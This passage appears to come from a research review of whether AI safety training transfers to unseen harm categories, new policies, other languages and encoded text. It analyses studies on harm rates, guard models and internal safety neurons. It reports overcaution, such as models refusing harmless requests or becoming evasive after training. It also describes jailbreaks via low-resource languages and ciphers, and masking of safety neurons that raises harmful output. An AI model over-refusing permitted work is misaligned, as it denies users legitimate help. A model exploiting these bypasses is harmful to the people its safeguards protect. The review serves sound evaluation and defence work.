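In an invented example, the model without safety training gives harmful responses to 60% of the requests, the held-out model to 25% and the full-coverage model to 10%. Training on other kinds of request therefore achieved (60 − 25) / (60 − 10), or 70%, of the reduction from full coverage. If the held-out model also refused 45% of the harmless counterparts and the full-coverage model refused 5%, much of that 70% would probably come from the held-out model refusing requests because their subject was unfamiliar.

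In the virtue-ethics models that Del Pinal and colleagues trained, the harm rate on chemical and biological requests was 97.6% without safety training, 44.3% after training on harassment alone and 8.6% with full coverage. Training on harassment alone therefore achieved 53.3 of the 89.0 points of reduction that full coverage did, a share of 60%. That is a lot of carry-over from harassment to weapons, but the held-out model still gave harmful answers about five times as often as the full-coverage one. The three rates should always appear beside the share, because they show this remaining gap and whether the share is stable. If full coverage only reduces harm from 12% to 10%, for example, an error of one point in the held-out rate moves the share by 50 points.

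If nobody has trained a full-coverage model, setting *F* to zero gives the share's lowest possible value, as long as the held-out training reduced harm at all. For o3's covert actions, this minimum is (13 − 0.4)/13, or 97%.

If the judge's error rates are the same for all three models, the errors cancel out of the share, even though each harm rate is wrong. But a judge's error rates may differ between models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on exam questions, scoring judges on a scale from 0 (no better than guessing) to 1 (perfect). In biology, one judge scored 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's. Applying the judge's error rates on one model to both could lead a tester to conclude confidently that the worse model was better. Safety training changes how a model writes, so the tester needs a human-labelled sample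 from each of the three models.

### What zero failures prove

A model can pass every trial in a test and still have a failure rate above zero. If the true rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in 100 trials is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3%. So 100 trials without a failure show, at 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 3%. In general, the upper limit at this confidence level is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so it takes about 3,000 trials without a failure to support a claim of less than 1 in 1,000.

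Ten rewordings of each of ten requests are not 100 independent trials, because a model that handles one wording safely will probably handle the others safely too. One model that Del Pinal and colleagues trained had a harm rate of 0.0% on harassment, but the test had only 21 harassment prompts, with five answers to each. If each prompt counts as one trial, the true rate could be as high as 13%. The researchers' confidence intervals allow for this by resampling whole prompts, but their significance tests count the five answers to each prompt as separate trials.

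The limit also applies only to requests drawn in the same way as the test requests. Attackers choose theirs differently.

### How a careful test can still mislead

Categories can overlap even after screening. Del Pinal and colleagues also trained models on examples about illegal acts, which they screened for misinformation but not for chemical or biological content. On chemical and biological requests, the virtue-ethics version had a harm rate of 8.1%, slightly lower than with full coverage. The safety reasoning may have carried over remarkably well, but overlap is at least as likely an explanation. For example, one prompt in their chemical and biological test is about where to buy party drugs, which is also an illegal act.

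A topic missing from safety training may still be common in pretraining data, which can include news reports, laws and other chatbots' refusals. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that models with only pretraining refused almost all of a set of unsafe prompts when the researchers started the reply with an apology. Safety training on other topics might therefore do little more than teach a model to start apologising, after which it refuses because of what it learned in pretraining. Safety training would still carry over to new topics, but perhaps not to harms that few people have written about. Testing the model without safety training can't rule out this explanation, because it only measures how often the model refuses when the apology isn't supplied.

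Inability can look like caution, especially in agents. Tang and colleagues collected 700 moments from real phone use at which the next action could be unsafe. In one, the user has asked for a song and the app requires a paid subscription. A safe agent asks before paying, an unsafe one subscribes, and an incapable one taps somewhere irrelevant. AutoGLM 9B avoided the unsafe action in 90.5% of cases, and the far more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 89.6%. But AutoGLM took the safe action in only 19.0% of cases, compared with Gemini's 62.0%. In most of the other cases, AutoGLM did nothing useful.

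Scoring safe, unsafe and useless actions separately solves much of this problem. *SABER* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, similarly gives no safety credit for a blanket refusal when there was a clear safe way to finish the task. Safety does not depend only on ability, since *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found that models with similar scores on general knowledge and science tests could differ considerably in safety. In the three-model comparison, the harmless counterparts also test ability if they require the same skills as the harmful requests.

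Test questions may have leaked into the training data, often in paraphrase. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched Olmo 3's training data for differently worded equivalents of benchmark questions. They found at least one for every problem in the coding benchmark MBPP. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates they found.

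In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the half the model had not seen, but it did not rise on a related benchmark. Holding out some of a benchmark's questions is therefore not enough to test whether training carries over to new kinds of request if the training data includes other questions from the same source. These were reasoning and coding tests, and results on safety benchmarks may differ. Still, a safety test should include requests that someone else wrote from scratch after training ended.

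### When the developer does not disclose its training data

Outsiders usually cannot run the three-model comparison on a commercial model, but they can measure how it behaves. If the model refuses harmful requests of a familiar kind and answers those of a new kind, its training did not make it safe on the new kind, whatever the data contained. If it refuses both, outsiders cannot conclude that its safety reasoning carried over, because the developer may have trained it on both.

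Testing with newly written prompts can reveal that a model depends on familiar ones. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten classifiers that screen requests for chat models. Qwen3Guard-8B correctly classified 91.0% of prompts from public collections but only 33.8% of 145 new ones. Difficulty probably doesn't fully explain this drop, because Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points on the same prompts. Still, the new prompts may have been harder, since many were disguised as business or research requests. A fairer comparison would match the old and new prompts for difficulty, perhaps by having people rate them without knowing which were new.

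An outsider can also check directly whether benchmark items leaked into the training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some base models, when given a few items from a benchmark, write out other items from it with their answers. This is strong evidence that the model was trained on those items, but a failure to recite them is only weak evidence that it wasn't, because the model may have learned from a paraphrase.

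The remaining option is to use a model whose training data is public, such as Olmo 3. Outsiders can search its data for the held-out kind of request and train all three versions themselves. The result would show whether a training method can make safety reasoning carry over to new kinds of request, but not whether it carries over in a particular company's model.

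## Harm categories left out of training

Del Pinal and colleagues ran the three-model comparison once with chemical and biological harm held out of training and once with misinformation held out. In both cases, safety training on a different category prevented more than half of the harmful answers that the model gave without safety training. The share prevented depended on the training category and the constitution, and the models' scores on familiar categories predicted it poorly.

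### Carry-over from one category to another

The researchers wrote four constitutions. Under the virtue-ethics constitution, drawn from Aristotle, the assistant should reason and judge well for its own sake. Under the deontological one, some acts are wrong whatever good they might do, and under the consequentialist one, only outcomes count. The fourth, called subordinate, adapts Aristotle's account of the natural slave, so the assistant leaves humans to set all goals and concerns itself only with carrying them out.

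One training prompt was a request for ways to ruin a co-worker's reputation. Mistral-7B, then trained only to be helpful, replied with more than 35 suggestions, starting with gossip. A far larger model, Hermes 3 405B, used one of the four constitutions to criticise and rewrite the reply over three rounds. All four led to a refusal, but for different reasons. The consequentialist refusal was based on harm to the whole team, and the deontological one on the co-worker's dignity. Mistral-7B then learned to answer the original prompt with the final version.

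The table shows how often each model gave a harmful answer to 240 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and to the requests in the two held-out categories.

| Constitution | All requests, full coverage | All requests, harassment only | All requests, illegal acts only | Chemical and biological, full coverage | Chemical and biological, harassment only | Misinformation, full coverage | Misinformation, illegal acts only |
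|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics | 4.4% | 22.0% | 9.5% | 8.6% | 44.3% | 4.1% | 13.3% |
| Deontological | 6.3% | 22.8% | 10.2% | 7.6% | 36.7% | 3.0% | 15.2% |
| Consequentialist | 7.8% | 18.5% | 13.3% | 13.8% | 31.9% | 5.2% | 24.4% |
| Subordinate | 15.8% | 35.8% | 19.4% | 10.5% | 44.3% | 24.1% | 28.9% |

Without safety training, the original model gave harmful answers to 92.1% of all requests, 97.6% of chemical and biological requests and 90.7% of misinformation requests. Even the least successful narrowly trained model, the subordinate one trained on harassment, gave harmful answers 56 percentage points less often than the original.

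Depending on the constitution, training on harassment closed 60% to 78% of the gap on chemical and biological requests, and training on illegal acts closed 78% to 93% of the gap on misinformation. The 93% is for the subordinate constitution, whose model still gave harmful answers to 28.9% of the misinformation requests. The percentage is that high only because full coverage had done little to reduce harmful answers.

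The choice of training category affected safety more than the choice of constitution did. Under every constitution, the model trained on illegal acts was safer overall than the one trained on harassment. Illegal acts are a broad category that includes 53 of the 240 test requests, so part of this advantage probably comes from overlap between the training and test requests. Still, a developer who can train on only a few categories would do better to choose broad ones.

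The ranking of the constitutions also changed. With full coverage, the virtue-ethics model was the safest overall. After training on harassment alone, the consequentialist model was safest, mainly because it did better on cybercrime and on chemical and biological requests. With full coverage, the consequentialist, deontological and virtue-ethics models performed almost equally on misinformation, but after training on illegal acts, the consequentialist model gave harmful answers there far more often than the other two. Del Pinal and colleagues use the term "projectability" for the ability to extend to unfamiliar requests, and argue that developers should measure it separately when they choose a constitution.

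The exact order is uncertain. The consequentialist model leads by 3.5 points overall, which is roughly the standard error of the difference if the five answers to each prompt usually agree. The gap on misinformation is 11 points but comes from only 54 prompts.

These models imitate finished answers without reasoning first, so written reasoning cannot have caused the carry-over. If a model trained to reason over a policy does just as well as they do on a harm category left out of its training, its developer cannot attribute that result to the reasoning without also training a version on the answers alone for comparison.

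### Emergent alignment and the persona explanation

Researchers had already found the reverse effect, emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad example, such as harmful medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated requests. Del Pinal and colleagues call their result emergent alignment and explain both effects with the persona selection model. On this hypothesis, a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and later training mostly selects and refines one of them. A character who refuses to help ruin a colleague's reputation is also likely to refuse to help poison people, so a few hundred examples about harassment can change answers about poisons.

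If training selects a character, that character should have views on topics the training didn't cover. The researchers tested this by asking each model whether it would say each of 360 statements about ethics. Before safety training, Mistral-7B agreed with 61% of the utilitarian statements and 63% of the deontological ones. The consequentialist model trained only on harassment refusals agreed with 84% of the utilitarian statements and 32% of the deontological ones, while its deontological counterpart agreed with 35% and 96%. Training on harassment refusals apparently gave the two models opposite moral outlooks.

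The results for the other constitutions are less clear. Mistral-7B agreed with 93% of the virtue-ethics statements before training, which left almost no room for virtue-ethics training to show an effect. Harassment training under the subordinate constitution raised agreement with statements about deferring to authority from 57% to 68%, but full-coverage training lowered it to 33%. The full-coverage model hedged on these statements, as it did on the other ethical questions, and rarely disagreed with them. This suggests that its training had made it evasive even on harmless questions.

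Del Pinal and colleagues take the opposite outlooks as evidence against a simpler account, that any sensible constitution just selects a generic good assistant. But the training answers often state the doctrine outright, so a model could learn to repeat it without acquiring a character. In the example about the co-worker, the final deontological answer includes the claim that the rightness of an action does not depend on its results, which is very close to some of the test statements. Even if each model does have its own character, the generic account may still explain the refusals, because all four constitutions greatly reduced harm on the held-out categories.

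A stronger test would interfere with the supposed cause. Orgad and colleagues did this for emergent misalignment, using models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports. They located a small set of parameters that contributed to the general misbehaviour and set them to zero before the fine-tuning. The models still learned the narrow behaviour but misbehaved much less elsewhere. Disabling parameters found with one subject often had the same effect when models were fine-tuned on another. Disabling the parameters behind harmful answers to direct requests did not. A model's willingness to help with harm and its tendency to misbehave unasked therefore seem at least partly separate, and carry-over in one may be weak evidence of carry-over in the other. Del Pinal and colleagues have no comparable experiment for emergent alignment.

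If the persona explanation is right, it may be a mistake to train a model on whichever constitution gives the best results in each category, such as virtue ethics for cybercrime and deontology for misinformation. Del Pinal and colleagues expect that this approach could produce excellent scores on familiar categories but leave the model an "ethical Frankenstein", with no settled character to extend to new ones. They have not tested such a mixture.

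### A classifier tested on unseen topics

Recognising a harmful request is easier than refusing it well, and a classifier tests recognition alone. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, built a small classifier that labels a prompt safe or unsafe and marks the words responsible for the label. They picked four topics at random from WildGuardMix, a collection of labelled prompts, removed every training example on those topics, and compared the resulting classifier with one trained on the full set. The scores below are F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe with the share of unsafe prompts that the classifier flags.

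| Topic | Trained on all topics | Topic left out |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| False or misleading information | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Fraud and assisting illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |

Islam and Surdeanu conclude that the classifier learned what unsafe requests have in common instead of memorising each topic's vocabulary. The scores for three of the topics are consistent with that conclusion. But the training data still included a second misinformation topic from WildGuardMix, about causing material harm by spreading misinformation. It also included topics related to fraud, such as cyberattacks and the theft of private information. Copyright, the topic on which the classifier failed, has no obviously related topic in the training data.

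Islam and Surdeanu call an F1 score of 62.2 "still reasonable" for an unseen topic, which seems generous. WildGuardMix attaches topics only to unsafe prompts. If each topic's test set contains only unsafe prompts, every flag is correct, and a score of 62.2 means the classifier caught about 45% of the copyright prompts, down from about 77%. The researchers measured false alarms only for classifiers trained on all topics, so their results don't show whether the classifiers with missing topics flagged more harmless prompts.

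### Whether harms set by law or convention carry over less

Copyright may be hard because the words of a song don't show that somebody owns them or that the owner's rights are still in force, whereas someone who knows chemistry can work out that instructions for a nerve agent are dangerous. Other categories may be hard for the same reason. A model might therefore extend its caution to new subjects when the danger is plain from the request, but not when the harm exists only because a law or a company's policy defines it.

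The classifier's results are slight evidence that copyright requests contain few words that identify them. Although its training included copyright examples, the classifier scored 47.7 on copyright when marking the responsible words, compared with 67 or more on every other topic.

Del Pinal and colleagues also had trouble with copyright, and dropped it from their HarmBench test because even the full-coverage models did badly on it. They suspect that the training prompts lacked good copyright examples or that there was a problem with the constitutions. This makes copyright a difficult category, but it doesn't show poor transfer, which would require full-coverage models to succeed where models trained without the category fail.

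Other results point the opposite way. Fraud is defined by law, and the classifier lost only one point on it. Much misinformation is legal, yet the Mistral models closed more of the gap on misinformation than on chemical and biological harm, which is plainly dangerous. The two tests used different training categories, so the comparison is not fair, but it does not favour the hypothesis.

The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it comes mostly from one topic in one small classifier. A proper test would hold out several categories of each sort in turn, keep the rest of the training set the same, and match the categories for how much they overlap with it. Until someone runs that test, a developer whose policy contains conventional rules, such as limits on financial advice or election material, has reason to include training examples of them and little basis for predicting what would happen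 without them.

### Shared and category-specific signals inside models

Carry-over between categories would be easier to understand if a model handled different harms with some of the same machinery. Orgad and colleagues looked for such machinery in the parameters that three open models use to produce harmful answers. They first used jailbroken versions of the models to collect harmful answers, then gave each parameter *W* the score

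*W* × ∂*L*/∂*W*,

where *L* is the loss on a harmful answer, which is high when the model finds the answer unlikely. A strongly negative score means that setting the parameter to zero would make the harmful answer less likely. The researchers took the parameters with the most negative scores, spared any that also mattered for ordinary tasks, and set the others to zero. They removed between 0.0005% and 0.001% of each model, or some 40,000 to 80,000 parameters out of 8 billion.

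Removing parameters found with harmful requests sharply reduced harmful answers, even under attacks that kept the model from refusing. Removing those found with malware requests alone also reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. For almost every pair of categories, removing the parameters found with one reduced harmful answers in the other. Removing random parameters of similar size had no such effect. In one Qwen model, the parameters for malware overlapped substantially with those for physical harm and hardly at all with those for answering trivia questions.

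This is one way that safety training on one category could affect others, but it does not show that training works that way. The nearest evidence comes from successive versions of Olmo 3. As training went on, harmful answers became separable from ordinary abilities. From preference tuning onwards, the researchers could impair the harmful answers even after they had stopped the model from refusing. They could not distinguish the effect of safety examples from that of further training in general, and their experiment did not vary which categories the safety examples covered.

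The shared parameters seem to be used more for producing harmful text than for judging it. After the removal, models could still identify harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples restored most of the harmful behaviour, so the models had also kept the knowledge it requires. They also became generally more cautious and refused more harmless questions about personal finance. If safety training works on the same parameters, it may be hard to make it carry over to new harms without also making models refuse similar harmless requests.

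Models also represent each category in its own way. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, studied 11 categories in three open models, using pairs of prompts that differed in little except intent. One pair asks for a plan to grow either cannabis or heirloom tomatoes in a hidden indoor operation. The average difference in a model's internal activations between the harmful and harmless prompts gives a direction for each category, *v*. Pooling all the categories gives a shared direction, *g*, here scaled to a length of 1. What is specific to the category is then

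*v* − (*v* · *g*) *g*,

the part of *v* that remains after subtracting everything that points along *g*.

To test whether this remainder still represents harm, the researchers added it to a model's activations while the model judged whether a harmless request could cause harm. Adding the remainder for hate or adult content often changed the answer to yes. The remainders for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy had smaller effects. Those for malware, fraud, economic harm, political campaigning and financial advice had little or no effect, and seem to represent mainly the subject. The order of the categories by size of effect was nearly the same in all three models, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.97.

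The order of the categories does not match the division between dangerous and conventional harms. Political campaigning and financial advice are conventional categories with weak signals of their own, but adult content is also conventional and has one of the strongest. Malware is dangerous and has a weak signal. A weak signal could mean two things. The shared direction may already cover the category, in which case training on other categories should improve how the model handles it, or the model may not clearly represent the category as harmful at all.

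Judging a request harmful did not reliably lead to refusing it either. In the Qwen model, the hate remainder raised the rate of harmful judgments by 60.6 points but made the model refuse only 1.0% of harmless requests. The illegal-activity remainder raised harmful judgments by 5.1 points and produced refusals 7.1% of the time. Most of the category-specific signals did strengthen the shared signal in later layers of the model, so the two kinds of signal are not independent.

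Park and colleagues kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one, so their results describe harms that the models already refuse. Studying harms that a model has not learned to refuse would be more useful for predicting whether its safety reasoning carries over, and the same method could do this if the researchers dropped that condition.

### Giving the model a new policy at run time

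A developer who identifies a new harm can write a rule about it and give the model that rule with each request, without retraining the model or relying on what it learned about other harms. A written rule can cover a harm that emerged after training, but not one that nobody has foreseen. The developer could also train the model on documents that describe the rule without showing it being followed.

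In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight reasoning models. They are guard models, which label people's messages or other models' answers instead of talking to users. Each reads a policy supplied by the developer, reasons about how it applies and gives a verdict. Unlike in deliberative alignment, the policy stays in the prompt, so it can change from one use to the next. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the approach for subtle subjects, for risks with too few examples to train a good classifier, and for uses where a well-explained label matters more than speed.

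In the main test in OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), a model received several policies at once and had to judge a text correctly under all of them to be counted correct. The larger safeguard model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%. The general models they were trained from scored about 32%, so the training helped. GPT-5 with reasoning, a larger model, scored 43.2%, and OpenAI's internal version of the safeguard model scored 52.2%.

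These figures understate how accurately the models judge individual policies, because a case counts as correct only if the model judges every policy correctly. With five policies, for example, a model that judged each one correctly 86% of the time would get all five right in only 47% of cases, if its errors were independent. It is also hard to tell from these figures how well the reasoning carries over, because OpenAI does not separate policies used in training from new ones.

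OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still beat a model that reasons from the policy. It also warns that the model's chain of thought may misstate the policy. Anyone checking a verdict should therefore compare the reasoning with the policy itself.

### Policies that could not have been in training

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) invented some of the policies in *SafePyramid* to make sure those policies were new. They wrote 1,000 conversations on ten subjects, including fraud, privacy and academic integrity, and gave each conversation three policies of increasing difficulty. The model has to list every rule that the conversation breaks.

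In the easiest policies, each rule applies independently. One might require a chatbot to make clear that its guidance about using a named person's social media posts is not legal advice. At the second level, rules interact. An exception waives that requirement if the user is under deadline pressure, but then the chatbot must tell the user to stop collecting data until a lawyer has approved it. The third level puts rules with the same structure in a fictional framework with its own concepts and terms, so that a model cannot rely on what it has already learned about safety.

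The table gives the share of cases in which a model listed exactly the right rules. In the rows marked "one rule at a time", the model judged each rule separately, with the relevant parts of the policy already gathered for it.

| Model | Separate rules | Interacting rules | Invented framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
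| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

Exact agreement is again a strict standard, since the invented policies contain 33 rules on average and a typical conversation breaks about seven. Of the rules that either GPT-5.5 or the answer key listed as broken, the two disagreed on 10.3% at the first level, 15.3% at the second and 30.8% at the third. The key may also contain errors, since other language models voted on its labels and experts who reviewed a sample agreed with the labels a little over 90% of the time. Neither the strict standard nor possible errors in the key account for the steep fall in agreement from the first level to the third.

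Much of the safeguard model's difficulty came from handling a whole policy at once. On interacting rules, its score rose from 2.0% to 42.3% when it could consider the rules one at a time. A developer could get some of this benefit by splitting a long policy into separate checks, though this would take many more calls to the model. The invented frameworks remained hard for every model, no matter how the researchers presented them.

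More reasoning helped most with the least familiar policies. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 at its lowest and highest reasoning settings and scored it on a measure that gives credit for near matches. The higher setting made little difference to scores on separate rules, but added 5.5 points on interacting rules and 14.5 on invented frameworks. Since the model and policies were the same at both settings, this is fairly direct evidence that reasoning helps a model apply rules it has never met. However, the experiment tested only how the model judges conversations, not how it acts.

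The typical mistakes also changed with the level. With separate rules, models often matched a keyword regardless of who said it or whether the speaker was rejecting the idea. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated the chatbot as endorsing a view it had only reported. With interacting rules, the most common error was applying an exception because one phrase seemed to fit it, while missing other details that ruled it out. In the invented frameworks, models more often misjudged when a conditional requirement took effect.

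### Whether the verdict depends on the rule

A guard model can reach the right verdict without using the policy if the content is harmful by ordinary standards. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) checked for this in *LPG* by deleting only the rule that a conversation broke. The conversation then complied with the policy, so the verdict should have changed to safe. Qwen3-4B, a small general model, changed its verdict in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, which was trained specifically to apply supplied policies, did so in 36%.

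DynaGuard also lost 7.4 points of accuracy when Li and colleagues reordered the rules, which should make no difference. They conclude that its specialised training had weakened an ability that general models retain. In their own training data, they vary the list of policies between examples and require the model to cite the rule that a conversation breaks, so that it cannot succeed by memorising a list.

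Training a model on written policies does not necessarily teach it to apply policies in general. *UniGuard* (2026) trained a small guard model on policies from PolicyGuardBench, a benchmark from *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) that pairs policies with records of agents' actions. The paper reports that this raised the model's score on the same benchmark's test set from 64.78 to 70.26 but barely changed its scores on two other benchmarks. The training and test policies came from the same field, so the gain shows little about how the model would handle new kinds of policy.

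Many tests of image classifiers have the same weakness. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) points out that developers usually train and test these classifiers under a single fixed policy. It instead trains a model under one policy and tests it under others with different categories. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) adds a check that would work equally well for text models. It keeps the image the same and changes the policy so that the correct decision also changes. A model that relies on a fixed sense of harm will get the decision wrong under one of the two policies.

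## Other languages and encoded text

When a request is new only in its language or encoding, the model can apply the rules it already has, as long as it recognizes the request as one it would refuse in English. Developers do most of their safety training in English, so people who write in other languages depend on that training carrying over.

### Early evidence on both sides

OpenAI fine-tuned InstructGPT (2022), one of the first instruction-following models, on mostly English examples, yet it also followed requests in other languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) cites similar work by Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), who found that tuning a model only in English can bring out abilities in other languages. If a few thousand English examples could teach a model to be helpful in other languages, they might also teach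 it to refuse harmful requests in those languages.

Refusals carried over less well to other languages. In 2023, Yong and colleagues translated harmful English requests into low-resource languages, which have little text for a model to learn from. The attack succeeded 79% of the time against GPT-4, compared with less than 15% for high-resource languages, according to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a systematic review by Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026). The review also covers a 2024 study by Deng and colleagues, who found harmful output about three times as likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

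These results are compatible with InstructGPT's if pretraining covers more languages than safety training does, which is the mismatched generalization that Wei and colleagues described. However, Shen and colleagues (2024) found that models also follow instructions less reliably in languages with fewer resources. Some of their apparent safety in the rarest languages may therefore come from an inability to carry out the request.

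Lemofouet and colleagues screened about 1,500 papers, partly with Claude Sonnet, and kept 50. They attribute the safety gap between languages to uneven pretraining data, a shortage of preference data from native speakers, poor transfer of safety representations, and tests that ignore local culture. The 50 studies used different models, prompts and judges, so their success rates can't be compared directly.

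### Encoded requests

Reasoning should work better on ciphers than on human languages, because decoding ROT13 recovers the original text exactly, while translating from Hausa can lose an idiom, a local product name or a threat that only a local reader would notice.

OpenAI says in its announcement of deliberative alignment that the method "enables strong generalization to out-of-distribution safety scenarios". Apart from the ROT13 example, the announcement gives no results for encoded or non-English prompts. It also doesn't compare a model whose safety training excluded such prompts with one whose training included them, so readers can't use it to calculate how much of the gap the training closed.

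Ciphers make the three-model comparison unusually well controlled, because the tester can encode requests that the models refuse in plain English while keeping the subject, wording and harm the same. The tester also needs to encode the harmless counterparts, since a model that learned to treat every cipher as evidence of bad intent would also refuse to help people solving puzzles.

### How far safety falls between languages

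Small open models still behave very differently across languages. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured how often harmful requests in English and several other languages succeeded against these models, with GPT-4o as the judge. AdvBench-x and MultiJail are collections of harmful requests in many languages. The table gives success rates for two chat models from 2024, before any extra training.

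| Model and test | English | Chinese | Korean | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, AdvBench-x | 1.0% | 1.2% | 5.0% | 6.7% | 5.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B, MultiJail | 2.5% | 9.5% | 14.6% | 20.3% | 14.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench-x | 1.5% | 12.5% | 19.2% | 40.1% | 48.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MultiJail | 14.6% | 20.3% | 52.4% | 49.5% | 37.8% |

English is the safest language in every row, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the model. On AdvBench-x, requests in Swahili succeeded about nine times as often against Llama as against Gemma. The order of the other languages also varies. On MultiJail, Llama was less safe in Korean than in Swahili, even though Korean has far more text online. A developer therefore can't safely predict a model's weak languages from the amount of text available in them.

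The judge, GPT-4o, may also make different mistakes in different languages. It presumably handles Korean better than Bengali, and correcting for this would require human labels in each language.

### Shared neurons and pathways

English safety training would be unlikely to help in other languages if a model used separate mechanisms to refuse in each one. Two studies looked for mechanisms that languages share, then disabled them to see whether refusals declined.

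Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, studied Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B in English and six other languages, including Thai, Bengali and Nepali. They treated each row or column of the weights in a model's attention layers as a neuron. They switched off each neuron in turn and measured how far the model's output representation moved. In each layer, they took the 3% of neurons with the largest effect on 802 jailbreak prompts and discarded any that were also in the top 3% on 1,000 ordinary prompts. This removed more than 90% of them and left a small set of safety neurons for each language. The shared safety neurons, which a language has in common with English, make up less than 0.3% of the total.

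Miao and colleagues looked for connections between neurons instead of single neurons, and in a different part of the network, the feed-forward layers. They studied the same two models and Gemma-2-9B, in English and nine other languages. They counted two neurons in neighbouring layers as part of a safety pathway if they tended to activate together on harmful requests and did so less on harmless ones. They also counted a pair if changing the first neuron's activity had an unusually large effect on the second. A shared pathway appears both in English and in another language.

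Each team then masked the parts it had found. The table shows how much this raised the success rate of harmful requests on AdvBench-x, in percentage points. There are as many random parts as shared ones.

| Study and model | Random parts | Parts shared with English | All safety parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | +0.3 | +9.5 | +25.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0 | +6.3 | +36.8 |
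| Miao and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | −0.2 | +59.1 | +50.2 |
| Miao and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | −0.2 | +21.3 | +28.9 |

Masking the parts that the models use for both English and other languages made the models less safe in those other languages. Masking random parts did not, so the shared parts help cause refusals in those languages.

It is less clear how much the other languages depend on the neurons they share with English. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these languages have no defences of their own and rely strictly on the shared neurons, which is a stronger claim than their figures support. On average, masking the shared neurons did between a sixth and two-fifths as much damage as masking all the safety neurons, although the second average also includes English. The pathway results fit the claim better, but in Qwen, oddly, masking only the shared pathways did more damage than masking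 all the pathways. Perhaps masking all of them also spoiled some of the harmful answers, in which case the success rate understates the effect on refusals.

Both teams also report that models are safer in languages that share more neurons or pathways with English. This is only a correlation. Plenty of pretraining text in a language might lead to both more detectable overlap with English and better refusals, without the overlap causing the better refusals.

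Masking also doesn't show how the shared parts came to matter. Both teams describe them as the means by which safety spreads from English to other languages. To test this, a researcher could train a model for safety in English alone, once normally and once with the shared parts frozen. If refusals in Bengali improved only in the normal run, safety would be spreading through the shared parts.

The most practical result is that training only a model's safety pathways can reduce harmful responses across languages more than ordinary fine-tuning does. Miao and colleagues updated less than 1% of Gemma's parameters, all in its safety pathways. This cut the average success rate of harmful requests on MultiJail from 12.3% to 2.3% across the five languages in the first table. In Bengali the rate fell from 20.3% to 4.1%. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the average only to 11.2%. Zhang and colleagues' related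 method lowered it to 3.3%, but it trains on the 802 jailbreak prompts translated into the target languages, so its gains in those languages come from training on them directly and don't count as carry-over. The distinction may not matter to a developer who can get decent translations, but it matters for languages that the prompts aren't translated into.

### English safety signals in four African languages

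*Refusal Direction is Universal* (2025) reports that 14 languages share a refusal direction, a direction in a model's internal activations associated with refusing. Oppong and colleagues tested whether something similar holds for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, which have much less training text than most languages in earlier work.

Native speakers corrected machine translations of Do-Not-Answer, an English collection of requests that a model should decline. They then rewrote each request the way people in their community would put it, keeping the harmful intent. A model that fails only on the second version has trouble with local expression, while one that fails on both has a more basic problem with the language.

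The researchers never looked at the models' answers. They compared internal activations in open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Let *e* be the average activation for harmful English prompts minus the average for safe English prompts, and let *t* be the same difference in another language. The share of the English signal that survives in the other language is

retained share = (*t* · *e*) / (*e* · *e*).

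A share of 100% would mean harmful prompts move the model's activity as far along the English direction as they do in English. A negative share means they move it the opposite way.

In Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5, the retained share for literal translations was below 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language, and negative in six of them. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. Local phrasing never changed the share by much more than three points, so the problem was already present with literal translations.

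Oppong and colleagues conclude that the models encode the harmful concepts but fail to connect them with their safety mechanisms. A closer look at the measure gives some support for this. The retained share equals

cos θ × |*t*| / |*e*|,

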